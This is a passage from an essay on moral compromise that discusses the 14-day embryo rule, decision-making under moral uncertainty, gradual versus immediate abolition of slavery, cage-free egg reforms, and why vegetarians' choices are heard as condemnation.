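For a quarter of a century this hardly mattered, because researchers could not reach the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) says that when Parliament set the limit, nobody could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days. In 2016, teams at Cambridge and Rockefeller universities grew them to 14 days, and scientists began to ask for a longer limit. Warnock opposed extending a limit that researchers had only just reached. The Progress Educational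 Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* reports that she thought the public needed more time to understand the work.

The 14-day limit is still the law in Britain. On 8 December 2026, after a long review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days, so that scientists could study how the neural tube closes and organs begin to form. Researchers would have to justify the limit for each project that went beyond 14 days. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, said that scientists had given up almost nothing when they accepted the old rule. She wondered whether it was ever a moral constraint, or only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

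Her question is difficult to answer because people accepted the limit for different reasons. Someone who believed that an embryo begins to matter as an individual when the primitive streak appears would consider 30 days far too late, while someone who accepted 14 days as a compromise to get research approved could be open to renegotiating it. The limit has given scientists and the public a clear rule for 36 years, but Parliament can't determine from its history which of these people is right.

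### What a shallow agreement can hide

People can agree on an unjust policy as easily as on any other. Warnock reports that many people in the 1980s felt "outrage and horror" at the idea of lesbian or gay parents. Some gave religious reasons, some utilitarian ones, and many gave none. Agreement on a law to keep lesbians from having children by donor insemination would have been an example of an incompletely theorized agreement.

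Her committee did not propose a ban. It observed that the public was divided about donor insemination in general, that women could inseminate themselves at home, and that enforcing a ban would mean intruding into people's houses. These were sensible reasons, and people who disapproved of lesbian parents could accept them. But they did not address whether that disapproval was justified. The 1990 Act required clinics to consider a child's "need for a father" before treating a woman, and Parliament did not remove those words until 2008.

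Sunstein admits that incompletely theorized agreements have disadvantages and that some abstractions are so invidious that judges should attack them openly. His defenders can add that agreement among people who start from different theories is some evidence that they are right. If a Catholic and a humanist independently conclude that an experiment on prisoners is wrong, the same mistake is less likely to have misled them both. This argument depends on their independence. People who disliked lesbian mothers had different justifications but had grown up with the same prejudice, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked.

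Who takes part also matters. No children or prisoners sat on the Belmont commission, although it was deciding what researchers could do to them. The commissioners seem to have taken their interests seriously, but people who are absent cannot object, and a compromise is easy to reach when the burden falls on somebody else. Some compromises of this sort are so bad that reformers should refuse them.

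A less obvious danger is that officials may not know what an agreed rule is for. Sunstein mentions that people can support disability benefits without a theory of which disabled people deserve what. Toulmin describes a disabled woman whose benefits did not cover her rent and food, and who earned a little by running a telephone answering service from her bed. The benefits office cut her payments and told her to return some of the money. She later killed herself. The television reporter who covered her case said there should be a rule to prevent such things, but Toulmin thought officials needed the discretion to bend existing rules. To use that discretion well, they would have to know whether the benefit was meant to relieve poverty or to replace lost earnings, and legislators can leave that question unsettled when they want a bill to pass.

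The objection is a better reason to review agreements than to refuse to make them. A complete but bad theory would offer no protection, and it may be harder to abandon than a bad rule because more depends on it.

### Choosing while unsure

Suppose the minister now knows all the facts about lead but does not know which moral theory is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about facts. She can ban leaded petrol at once, lower the legal limit on lead a little each year, or change nothing.

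Her credence, or degree of belief, is 0.5 in a theory that puts most weight on not harming children, 0.3 in one that puts most weight on leaving people free to use what they have lawfully bought, and 0.2 in utilitarianism. If she followed the theory she finds most credible, she would ban the fuel. But she thinks that theory is as likely to be wrong as right, and if the liberty theory is correct, the ban would be a serious injustice.

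In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend treating the problem like a bet. Let *p*ᵢ be her credence in theory *i*, and let *v*ᵢ(*A*) be the value of option *A* if that theory is true. The expected choiceworthiness of *A* is the sum of credence times value over all the theories:

EC(*A*) = *p*₁*v*₁(*A*) + *p*₂*v*₂(*A*) + *p*₃*v*₃(*A*).

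When she can compare the values, she should choose the option with the highest sum. Suppose she gives the ban a low utilitarian score because a sudden change would leave parts of the country without fuel.

| | Children (0.5) | Liberty (0.3) | Utilitarianism (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10 | −10 | 0 | 2 |
| Phased limit | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5.1 |
| No change | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |

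For the phased limit, the sum is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5, or 5.1. This is easily the highest total, although the limit is the best option only under utilitarianism, the theory she finds least credible. It does well because it is never much worse than the best option under any of the theories, whereas the ban could be a disaster. A half-measure can therefore be the right choice for someone unsure of her principles, even if she would reject it if she were certain of either of the two theories she finds more credible.

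### Comparing one theory with another

The scores are the weak point. The minister can perhaps say that, on the liberty theory, the ban is seven times as far below no change as the phased limit is. But she can't determine from that theory whether one of its points is worth as much as a point on the utilitarian scale. If she multiplies all its scores by ten, the theory's ranking of the options and the proportions between the gaps stay the same, but the sums change so that the ban falls to −25, the phased limit gets 10.5, and no change wins with 12.4.

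This is the problem of comparing value between theories. It is like adding prices in three currencies without knowing the exchange rates. Adding the same number to every score on one theory doesn't change how the three options rank, since it raises them all equally, but changing the size of that theory's unit can.

She may not need an exact rate. If her other scores stay the same, the phased limit scores highest whenever she multiplies the liberty scores by anything between about 0.14 and 6.8. Below that range the ban scores highest, and above it making no change does. Her rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of several in either direction and still be good enough for this decision, much as a partial ranking of justice can be. But she does have to believe that some rate exists, which some philosophers doubt.

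Theories with absolute prohibitions cause worse trouble. If destroying an embryo is infinitely bad according to one theory, even a one-in-a-million credence in that theory makes the expected choiceworthiness of embryo research infinitely negative. Members of Warnock's majority would then have had to vote against research merely because they could not be completely certain that the minority was wrong.

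One way to avoid this problem is to rescale each theory's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. The ban then scores 0.5, the phased limit about 0.81 and no change 0.38. Multiplying the liberty scores by ten no longer has any effect. When theories are not comparable, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalize the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This also favours the phased limit.

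Both methods give two theories held with equal credence the same influence, even if the choice hardly matters on one and matters enormously on the other. Adding an option nobody would choose can also change the range method's result. If someone proposed adding extra lead to petrol, and this scored −90 on the children theory, the gap between a ban and no change would shrink from that theory's whole range to a tenth of it.

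### Parliaments and bargains

Nick Bostrom, working with Ord, suggested that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. The person then does what the parliament decides.

If the minister's parliament had 100 members, 50 would support the children theory, and with one more delegate they could ignore everyone else. To prevent this, Bostrom proposes that the delegates act as if the winner will be drawn by lot, with each option's chance proportional to its votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Without a deal, they would then expect a 50% chance of the ban, a 30% chance of no change and a 20% chance of the phased limit.

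On the children theory, this lottery scores 6.4 on average and the phased limit scores 7. On the liberty theory the scores are −3.4 and 2, and on the utilitarian theory they are 1.6 and 5. All 100 delegates therefore do better by agreeing on the phased limit. Nobody has to say how much a point on one theory is worth on another to reach this result. If the liberty scores were multiplied by ten, for example, those delegates would compare −34 with 20 and still prefer the phased limit.

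Delegates can also trade. If the utilitarians care little about aircraft fuel, they might give way on it in exchange for support on hospitals. An absolutist with few delegates could not bring decisions to a halt, as he would if they were made by summing expected values, but he might win concessions on the subject he cared about most.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied a more exact version based on the mathematician John Nash's bargaining theory. It measures each party's gain from what that party would get if the talks failed, multiplies the gains together with adjustments for credence, and selects the option with the highest product. Multiplying one party's scores by ten changes the product for every acceptable option by the same factor, so the winner stays the same.

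The outcome depends on what happens if the talks fail. If failure means the lottery, only the phased limit, of the three policies, leaves everyone better off. If failure means the law stays as it is, the liberty delegates already have their favourite option and can refuse every deal. Real legislatures usually keep the existing law when talks fail. This gives a large advantage to people who like that law, and Warnock was lucky to face so few of them.

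### Whether the method needs a theory too

Moral parliaments and expected-value calculations are only as good as the credences people put into them. An inquisitor who is 90% sure that he must burn heretics may find that burning them has the highest expected choiceworthiness. That choice may make sense given his beliefs, but burning people is still wrong. The minister should not treat her colleagues' votes as credences, since a view does not become more likely to be true when more people find it convenient. She has to test her credences by looking at arguments and at cases where the answer is clear.

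A perfectionist can object more generally that the minister needs a reason for choosing one of expected choiceworthiness, a parliament or her favourite theory over the others. That reason must come from a theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty, which is also unfinished. If she weighs the methods by how credible she finds them, she will need another method for that, and so on without end.

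She can't prove that any of these methods is neutral, and the choice between them sometimes matters. Following her favourite theory, for example, leads to the ban. But her original sum, both ways of rescaling it and the parliament with its lottery all lead to the phased limit, so she can adopt it without deciding which of the four is right. This is an incompletely theorized agreement among methods. Like Toulmin's commissioners, she can be surer of the conclusion than of any of the arguments for it.

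The perfectionist also offers her a method, which is to leave the law alone until she has a perfect theory. This amounts to choosing no change, however likely she thinks each theory is. That option comes last in her original calculation, so he would need a theory to explain why she should choose it anyway.

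## Gradual reform and the refusal to compromise: slavery and farm animals

The minister's phased limit on lead did better than both an immediate ban and no change. British abolitionists had reached much the same conclusion about slavery in 1823. Parliament had banned the slave trade in 1807 but left about 700,000 people enslaved in the British West Indies. Baker (2024) explains in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* that the abolitionists had deliberately left slavery itself alone because a powerful planters' lobby treated any attack on it as an attack on property. They had also expected the end of the trade to improve the slaves' lives and lead gradually to their freedom. When this didn't happen, they asked Parliament for gradual emancipation. Their leader in the Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, hoped to start a process that would end slavery, "though not speedily".

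### Heyrick's attack on her own side

The gradualists argued mainly that people degraded by slavery were not yet ready to use their freedom well, and that Parliament might grant a modest request but would certainly refuse one for immediate abolition. Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, rejected both arguments in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824).

She replied that slavery had caused the degradation, so keeping people enslaved until they recovered was like keeping a patient in a plague hospital until he was fit for fresh air. She also cited the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson, who had studied more than 500,000 freed slaves, many of them freed suddenly in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. He had found no massacres or refusals to work. His account was too favorable, since Haiti's new ruler ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists in 1804. But the killings followed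 a French attempt to restore slavery, so they are hardly an argument for withholding freedom.

Heyrick observed that the planters were just as furious about gradual emancipation as about immediate emancipation, so moderation had gained the abolitionists nothing. She thought it had also lost them support, because strong feeling fades and a gradual plan "would beget a gradual indifference to emancipation itself". As evidence, she pointed out that many people had boycotted West Indian sugar in the 1790s but stopped when Parliament banned the slave trade, because they assumed slavery would soon end too. The latest gradual proposals would have freed only the slaves' descendants, so the people who had suffered most would get nothing.

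Heyrick wanted to revive the boycott of slave-grown sugar. She compared people who bought the sugar to receivers of stolen goods, and thought slavery would end if a tenth of the population gave it up, though she gave no source for that figure. *On Political Purity Tests* (Holdier, 2020) describes the philosopher Alexis Shotwell's argument that moral purity is impossible for people who depend on each other, and that pursuing it gets in the way of shared projects. Heyrick's call for readers to wash their hands of slavery might suggest that she cared mainly about purity, but her boycott was itself a shared project, in which she expected each household to persuade its neighbours until the planters had no market.

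She needed only the principle that a slave has a right to liberty, which she could defend by appealing to the Bible or the British constitution, depending on the reader. She was therefore not a perfectionist in the sense of demanding a complete theory.

### Garrison's demand and his forecast

Several American states had already tried gradual abolition. Menschel (2001) names five northern states whose laws took half a century to dismantle slavery. Under Pennsylvania's 1780 law, children born to enslaved mothers from 1 March that year would become free at 28, according to Macmillan's *Equality and Slavery*. The oldest would turn 28 in 1808, and the law did not free anyone already enslaved. Pennsylvania didn't fully abolish slavery until 1847.

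William Lloyd Garrison, who became the best-known American abolitionist, supported gradual abolition in a speech in 1829. He withdrew this support in January 1831 in the opening editorial of his newspaper, the *Liberator* (reprinted in *William Lloyd Garrison*), and asked God, his country and the slaves to pardon him. In *The “Oughtness” of Life was Primary for Garrison*, Seldon credits Black residents of Boston and Baltimore with changing his mind, and thinks Heyrick's pamphlet probably influenced him too.

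Garrison demanded immediate abolition but did not expect to get it. In a passage that Hummel quotes in *Garrison, William Lloyd (1805-1879)*, he predicts that abolition will be gradual in the end, however earnestly people urge that it be immediate. "We have never said that slavery would be overthrown by a single blow," he continues, only that it ought to be. Similarly, a woman whose house is on fire asks the firemen to come at once, even though she knows they will take a while to arrive.

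The distinction answers the complaint that immediate abolition was unrealistic, but it doesn't help a reformer decide whether to accept a partial reform. Garrison's answer became more drastic over time. By 1842 he was calling the US Constitution "a covenant with death" and wanted the North to leave the Union. He also opposed voting. The movement, which had about 200,000 members by 1840 in a country of 17 million, split into hostile factions, partly over his views. During the Civil War he changed course and supported Abraham Lincoln, whom other abolitionists criticized for compromising.

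### The Act of 1833

In Britain, the demand for immediate abolition spread from the edges of the movement. The Sheffield Ladies Anti-Slavery Society, founded in 1825, was among the first groups to adopt it, according to Sheffield Libraries (2020). In 1831 younger abolitionists formed the Agency Committee, which asked candidates in the 1832 election to pledge support for immediate abolition. More than 200 candidates who made the pledge won seats.

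Other things had changed in the same two years. A Whig government took office in November 1830. About 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled at Christmas 1831. Reports of how brutally the authorities crushed the revolt led some MPs to call for immediate emancipation to prevent a civil war. Parliamentary reform then abolished many of the tiny constituencies that planters had used to get allies into the Commons.

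Even so, the planters got much of what they wanted. The Act of August 1833 applied to more than 800,000 people, according to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022). It awarded their owners £20 million, equal to 40% of government spending that year, or about £25 for each enslaved person. Only children under six became free when the Act took effect in August 1834. Everyone else became an "apprentice" and had to keep working for the same owner without pay, for four years if they worked in the house or six if they worked in the fields.

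The historian Nicholas Draper, cited by BusinessDay, puts the payment at about £30 million less than the slaves' market value in the 1820s, so the owners received roughly 40% of that value in cash. Beauvois treats the years of forced labour as a second form of compensation. The enslaved people received no compensation, although Heyrick had argued nine years earlier that any compensation was due to them first. According to Shepherd and Reid, about half of the money went to some 3,000 people in Britain. The government did not finish repaying the debt until 2015, so taxpayers in Britain who were descended from the slaves helped to repay it.

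Apprentices gained some rights. According to the National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims*, employers had to feed and clothe them and could not split up their families, and apprentices could buy their release even if the employer objected. Magistrates, not owners, now ordered punishments. But James Williams, an 18-year-old apprentice in Jamaica, reported that he had never been flogged as a slave but had been flogged seven times since the new law began. Documenting the American South's *James Williams, b. ca. 1819* summarizes his account of the prison treadmill, where guards tied exhausted prisoners to the bar by their wrists and whipped them.

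Joseph Sturge, an English campaigner, paid for Williams's freedom and published his story in June 1837. An official inquiry then heard from more than 120 apprentices and confirmed the story. Discovering Bristol's *The end of slavery* describes how campaigners organized petitions that attracted working-class as well as middle-class support. Apprenticeship ended on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers, and about 750,000 people became free.

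Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed all its slaves at once in 1834, and King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* calls this bold measure a success. Antigua had little unoccupied land, so most freed people had to go on working for the planters. Jamaica's planters had more reason to fear losing their workers, which explains why they wanted apprenticeship but doesn't justify forcing freed people to work for them.

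### What the compromise cost

The Act allowed employers to demand up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week from field apprentices. Over four years that comes to as many as 9,360 hours each, and the early end to apprenticeship spared them up to 4,680 more. Taxpayers funded the bargain, while the people the Act was supposed to free endured unpaid labour and floggings without having been asked whether they accepted it.

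An MP who wanted immediate freedom still had to decide how to vote. Suppose that a year of apprenticeship was *h* times as bad as a year of slavery, and that apprenticeship would last six years. If the only alternative was to wait *D* years for a law that freed everyone at once, rejecting the bill would help the enslaved only if

*D* < 6*h*.

For rejecting the bill to be the better choice, the better law would have had to arrive within three years if apprenticeship was half as bad as slavery, or within six if it was just as bad. Williams would have considered even the second assumption generous to apprenticeship. Abolitionists had already spent ten years asking for gradual emancipation, so it was reasonable to vote for the bill. It was also reasonable for Sturge to keep attacking the law after it passed. Someone who expected him to succeed in four years would have had even less reason to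 reject the bill, because the condition would then be *D* < 4*h*.

Heyrick had predicted that half-measures would make people indifferent. She was largely right about 1807, after which the boycott lapsed and the parliamentary campaign against slavery did not revive for 16 years. But public pressure helped to end the 1833 settlement after only five years. A large group of campaigners had never accepted apprenticeship as just, and Williams had given them evidence that it was cruel. The demand for immediate freedom may therefore have contributed as much after the compromise as before it.

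The NESS's *The Perfect is the Enemy of the Good* (2017) objects that people who cite slavery to defend moral purity usually leave out the compromises that helped to end it, such as the ban on the slave trade. It concludes that the abolitionists were needed to make the moral case but would not have succeeded without pragmatists. That may well be right, but we can't test it, because we can't observe how the 1830s would have gone without Heyrick or without Buxton.

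The American case is even harder to interpret, because slavery there ended in a war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers. Garrison opposed compensation, but even he wrote that he would rather meet the slaveholders' most exorbitant demands than see their victims never freed. A reformer's willingness to compromise is not enough if the other side refuses. In 1862 Lincoln offered to pay for gradual emancipation in the slave states that had stayed in the Union, and their representatives turned him down.

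### Bigger cages, no cages or no farms

In *Rain Without Thunder* (1996), the law professor Gary Francione applies an argument like Heyrick's to farm animals. He says that because the law treats animals as property, it protects them only as far as this suits their owners. Welfare reforms mostly stop farmers from wasting animals and reassure customers that they can eat eggs with a clear conscience. Campaigners who praise a supermarket for selling cage-free eggs also seem to approve of eggs. Francione thinks they should promote veganism instead, even though many meat-eaters will feel judged.

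He doesn't reject every partial step. He would accept a law that completely banned some form of exploitation without replacing it with a gentler one. A cage ban fails this test because farmers move the hens into barns. Farmers still kill the hens when they lay fewer eggs, and most hatcheries kill male chicks on the day they hatch.

The barren cages that the European Union banned from 2012 gave each hen 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. The Welfare Footprint Project, a research group, estimates that keeping a hen in an indoor aviary instead of a barren cage spares her at least 275 hours of disabling pain over her laying life. Estimates like this rely heavily on judgement, since nobody can measure a hen's pain directly, but they would have to be wildly wrong for cage bans to do hens no good.

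It has also affected many hens. In the United States, the share living outside cages rose from less than 10% in 2015 to about 40%, or some 120 million birds, at the end of 2024. In the EU, the share was about 60% in 2023.

The rules on caging hens are patchy. The EU still allows "enriched" cages, which give each hen 750 square centimetres, a perch and a nest. After 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline and was still consulting the public in 2025. The United States has no federal ban, but about ten states have passed laws against keeping hens in cages, and several of these also forbid the sale of eggs from caged hens. California's law also covers pigs, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld it against a challenge from pork producers. In July 2025 the federal government sued to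 overturn the state's egg rules, arguing that they raised prices.

Producers have fought these laws hard, which is evidence against Francione's claim that the laws only help them run their farms efficiently. His warning about settling for too little has more support. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States agreed with the main egg producers' association to seek a federal law making enriched cages the national standard, and in return it suspended its campaigns for state ballot measures. The bill failed, and by 2016 many of America's largest food companies had pledged to buy only cage-free eggs, which is more than the bill would have required. If the bill had passed, farmers would have spent those years paying for new cages and would have had a strong reason to resist further change.

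Researchers can test, at least on a small scale, whether reforms make the public complacent. Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Maya Mathur (2022) randomly assigned 1,520 people to read about current farming practices, welfare reforms or an unrelated topic, and then measured their opposition to animal farming. Reading about current practices increased opposition slightly. Opposition among those who read about reforms fell between that of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. Further analysis suggested that reading about reforms may have affected people in opposite ways that cancelled out. The experiment does not support the fear that reforms make people complacent or the hope that they make people want more. But it tested the effect of a few minutes' reading, whereas Heyrick was worried about what happens over many years.

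### What the two histories can show

The history of antislavery shows that a colony could free everyone at once without disaster, and that a compromise could be a stage in a campaign rather than its end. Gradual abolition in Pennsylvania shows that a compromise can also last for most of a century. These cases don't show how likely each outcome is. In addition, people study abolition because it succeeded. Many uncompromising movements have failed, and hardly anyone remembers them, so famous victories make refusal to compromise look more effective than it is.

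The two cases also differ in ways that matter to a campaigner. Enslaved people rebelled, and Williams could tell the British public what apprenticeship was like, but hens depend entirely on people to film and publicize their conditions. The 1833 Act also set a date by which forced labour had to end, while no cage ban sets a date for the end of egg farming. A campaigner who thinks farming hens is wrong can't treat a cage ban as gradual abolition unless she has reason to expect further reform. She can still support the ban for the sake of the hens alive now.

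### What reformers may not trade

These comparisons weigh every compromise's benefits against its harms, but the philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks people should refuse some compromises whatever the consequences. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), he calls these "rotten" and defines them as agreements to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. He thinks people should judge all other compromises case by case, and may sometimes accept even an unjust one for the sake of peace.

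The US Constitution of 1787 is a strong candidate for what Margalit calls a rotten compromise. To win southern support, its framers protected the slave trade until 1808 and required free states to return people who escaped slavery. Northerners who accepted those terms were promising to help keep slavery going. Their defenders can say that without the bargain there would have been no Union and southern slavery would have survived anyway, but on Margalit's view that would not excuse the bargain.

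The 1833 Act is a less clear case because Margalit's test depends on the word "maintain". The Act brought slavery closer to an end than the existing law did, but apprenticeship prolonged forced labour compared with what Antigua did. It seems fair to use the comparison with Antigua when judging the politicians who wrote apprenticeship into the bill, and the comparison with the existing law when judging an MP who could only vote for or against the whole bill. Margalit's test doesn't cover hens, since it concerns cruelty and humiliation that deny people's humanity. Anyone who wants to extend it to hens must first argue that they matter in a similar way, which is what Francione and the farmers disagree about.

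Haldane (2008), in *Ethics, Politics and Imperfection*, draws a similar line, but around acts rather than agreements. He compares moral prohibitions to boundary walls. "Do no evil" rules out certain policies altogether, but within the walls morality doesn't determine which policy to choose, and politicians need practical wisdom. Haldane thinks that people are too ignorant and too easily corrupted to organize a whole society around a complete moral doctrine, so within those limits they should aim for what is good and acceptable rather than perfect. He also fears that leaders who aim at perfection and fail will use their failure as an excuse to give up on ethics.

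Garrison accepted the same boundary. In an editorial reprinted in *Immediate Abolition*, he wrote that people should "never do evil that good may come", and he applied this to violent slave revolts as well as to slavery. But it is hard to tell whether a legislator is doing evil or only failing to prevent all of it. Haldane gives the example of a politician who believes that abortion is absolutely wrong but votes for a law that permits it, and he finds this intolerable. An MP who believed that forced labour was absolutely wrong might likewise seem unable to vote for apprenticeship.

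Pope John Paul II wrote in 1995 that a legislator who cannot ban abortion, and whose opposition to it is well known, may support a law that limits the harm. By that reasoning, the MP could vote for the 1833 Act if immediate freedom was unattainable. He could also agree to pay the owners, however little they deserved it, because spending public money is not evil in itself. But he could not promise to hunt down apprentices who ran away, even if the planters' votes depended on it.

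### Misusing the proverb

People who want a compromise often say, "Don't let the perfect be the enemy of the good." Legal Planet's *Perfection*, by a lecturer in energy law and policy, argues that this is mostly a debating tactic. People who use the tactic compare a weak proposal with an impossible one that nobody has asked for, so that anyone who criticizes the weak one seems to be demanding perfection. If the policy later fails, they can say they never claimed it was perfect.

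His main example is California's decision to favour natural gas over coal to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Policymakers didn't consider that methane leaks might make a gas plant as bad for the climate as a coal plant, or worse. The state now has billions of dollars' worth of gas infrastructure that it is trying to stop using. Critics who asked about leaks wanted to know whether gas was better than coal, as a pragmatist should, rather than demanding a perfect fuel.

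The opposite tactic, using the nirvana fallacy to block a measure one would dislike anyway, is also common. For example, the NESS points out that opponents of fluoride in drinking water argue that it doesn't eliminate tooth decay and that people could simply brush their teeth properly.

Heyrick had already answered the proverb's usual advice, writing that the abolitionists were so afraid of losing everything by asking for too much that they now risked "losing all by having asked too little". Anyone who tells a reformer to accept a half-measure should be able to say which better option is unavailable and how they know. In 1833 the defenders of apprenticeship could plausibly say that the planters' allies would fight a bill for immediate emancipation. They had much less evidence that freed people would not work, a claim that was being tested in Antigua within a year.

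## Why moral disagreement is heard as condemnation

Elizabeth Heyrick openly condemned people who bought West Indian sugar, comparing them to receivers of stolen goods. But a hostess of the 1820s could also feel accused by a visitor who merely took her tea without sugar.

1. If it is wrong to buy slave-grown sugar, it is wrong for anyone in my position.
2. I buy it.
3. So my visitor thinks I am doing wrong.
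4. So she thinks I deserve blame.
5. So she thinks I am a bad person.

The visitor may believe all of this, but her principle only commits her to thinking that the hostess is doing wrong. The reasoning also applies only to people who break the principle, whereas the usual complaint is that anyone who holds a moral principle condemns everyone who disagrees with it. A man who defends slave-grown sugar but buys none because he dislikes sweet things doesn't break the visitor's principle, however strongly he disagrees with it.

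### What a moral claim implies about other people

The hostess is right that moral claims apply to more than one person. Philosophers call this universalizability, and Frankena illustrates it in *Ethics* with an example. Jones tells you that you ought to do one thing, but yesterday he told Smith to do something else in the same kind of situation. You ask him what the difference is. If he replies only that it was a different day and a different person, he doesn't seem to be giving moral advice. Frankena concludes that anyone who judges an act right must also judge right any act that is like it in the relevant respects.

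He argues that moral judgements need reasons, and that a reason can't apply in only one case. If the visitor avoids sugar because overseers flog people to produce it, her reason applies to anyone who buys sugar, so she can't honestly add that buying it is wrong only for her.

R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who gave universalizability its name, thought that people contradict themselves if they say they ought to do something but nobody else in relevantly similar circumstances ought to. He also thought that moral claims are partly instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on his view, "you ought to stop" entails "stop". This may be why moral claims sound bossy even when the speaker is polite. But telling people what to do is different from accusing them of something, as when a flight attendant tells a passenger to fasten his seat belt.

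Hare became almost a vegetarian. He took the arguments against eating meat seriously, but said gardening had done more than argument to change his diet. Anyone who felt accused on seeing what he ate would have been mostly wrong about why he ate it.

Even someone with a moral reason for her diet may not think everyone else is doing wrong. The phrase "relevant respects" allows for differences between people, so a vegetarian can make an exception for somebody who would fall ill without meat. Meilaender (1980), in *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me*, argues that universalizability applies only to a limited part of morality, mainly strict duties such as keeping promises, and he wants to leave room for vocation in the rest. A woman may feel she ought to spend her life nursing the dying without thinking that every healthy adult should do the same.

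*A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake?* discusses another possibility, from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Her puzzle is about vegetarians who think it wrong to eat meat but live among people who eat it. They might refuse to cook meat for their friends, but should they also refuse to split a restaurant bill equally, since their share would help pay for somebody's steak? Harman suggests that we can make sense of how they behave if they see eating meat as a moral mistake that people are nevertheless permitted to make. This would suit a vegetarian who happily splits the bill, but not one who thinks that slaughterhouses are as bad as slavery.

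Such a vegetarian has to accept that most of her friends do something seriously wrong several times a week, but she doesn't have to conclude that they are bad people. A person can do wrong without deserving blame, like the driver who had never heard that lead was harmful, and can deserve blame for one thing while being admirable in most others. Chappell tells his students that he eats meat he can't really justify, and he presumably doesn't conclude that he is a bad person. Anyone who admits to breaking their own principle must either think badly of themselves or accept that doing wrong doesn't always make someone a bad person. People are often more lenient with themselves than with others, so this shows only that they can make that distinction, not that they make it when judging others.

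### Judging and condemning

Psychologists have often treated moral judgement and moral condemnation as the same thing. Hejlesen (2025) separates them in *‘I Condemn!’*. "It is wrong to steal" is only a judgement, whereas "Thieves should be ashamed of themselves" also expresses disapproval. Someone can also say that helping people in need is good without saying that only a monster would refuse.

On this account, the visitor who takes no sugar may have judged her hostess, but she hasn't condemned her, because she has said nothing. The distinction between judging and condemning is less helpful once she speaks. "It is wrong to buy that sugar" is a judgement in a philosophy seminar, but it sounds much more like a condemnation to someone who is serving the sugar. Hejlesen's examples make the difference look clearer than it usually is, since all his condemnations insult somebody's character, while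 his definition also covers disapproval of an act. Even a speaker who avoids attacking people's character therefore can't fully control whether they hear disapproval.

To examine what condemnation is for, Hejlesen analysed three posts on X from October 2024, after Iran fired about 200 missiles at Israel. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, condemned the broadening of the conflict without naming Iran. In response, Israel Katz, then Israel's foreign minister, barred him from the country for failing to condemn Iran unequivocally and accused him of backing terrorists. Guterres then condemned the Iranian attack by name, but insisted that his first post should already have been clear.

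Hejlesen concludes that people condemn to assign responsibility and to press somebody to act. He adds that condemning can also be a way to avoid acting, because it lets people feel they have done something. He calls this theory crude and provisional, and three posts can't show how common any of it is. But the exchange suggests a difficulty for anyone who tries to avoid condemning others, since Katz treated a missing condemnation as support for the other side. If a minister bans leaded petrol without criticizing the drivers who use it, they may feel accused anyway, while campaigners may accuse her of making excuses for them.

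### What meat-eaters expect vegetarians to think

Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, studied how people react to others who they think are judging them. In the first of two studies, 47 meat-eating psychology students rated how moral various people were, from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral), and guessed what ratings vegetarians would give.

| | Vegetarians | Non-vegetarians | Gap |
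|---|---|---|---|
| Students' own ratings | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Ratings they expected from vegetarians | 2.02 | −0.87 | 2.89 |

The students thought vegetarians were slightly more moral than other people, but they expected vegetarians to see a difference nine times as large. They rated themselves at 1.60, well above both groups, but thought that a vegetarian who saw what they normally ate would rate them at −0.47.

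Each student then wrote down three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Five judges who did not know the purpose of the study rated how positive or negative the words were. Forty-seven percent of the students gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy", "self-righteous" or "sadistic". The most common word was "healthy", and others included "brave" and "caring". Students who expected vegetarians to feel more superior to non-vegetarians chose more negative words, with a correlation of −.52. One student added that vegetarians should eat whatever they liked, since nobody cared, but stop giving other people grief about their food.

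The correlation doesn't show that expecting criticism makes people hostile, because people who already dislike vegetarians may assume that they are smug. The students had also just guessed what vegetarians thought of them, which may have made their words harsher.

The second study tested this by changing the order of the questions. Minson and Monin randomly assigned 255 meat-eating students either to think about how vegetarians would judge them and then rate vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence, or to do the rating first. On a scale where higher scores are more negative, the average was 3.79 for students who thought about being judged first and 3.62 for the others. This is evidence that expecting reproach affects people's opinions, but the effect is small, about a third of a standard deviation. Both averages were on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint, so students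 who thought about being judged first were still positive about vegetarians on average, but less so than the others.

Thinking first about being judged led students to rate vegetarians worse, but these students then defended meat-eating slightly less. Minson and Monin suggest that criticizing vegetarians may have left the students with less need to reject the case against meat. They had not predicted this result, and it was only marginally significant, so it should give campaigners little reassurance.

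### Whether the fear is justified

Minson and Monin put the question to vegetarians in a follow-up with 67 people from the same student population, 24 of them vegetarians. The meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat-eaters' morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians' actual average rating was −0.33. The meat-eaters exaggerated how harshly vegetarians judged them, but they were right that the judgement was negative.

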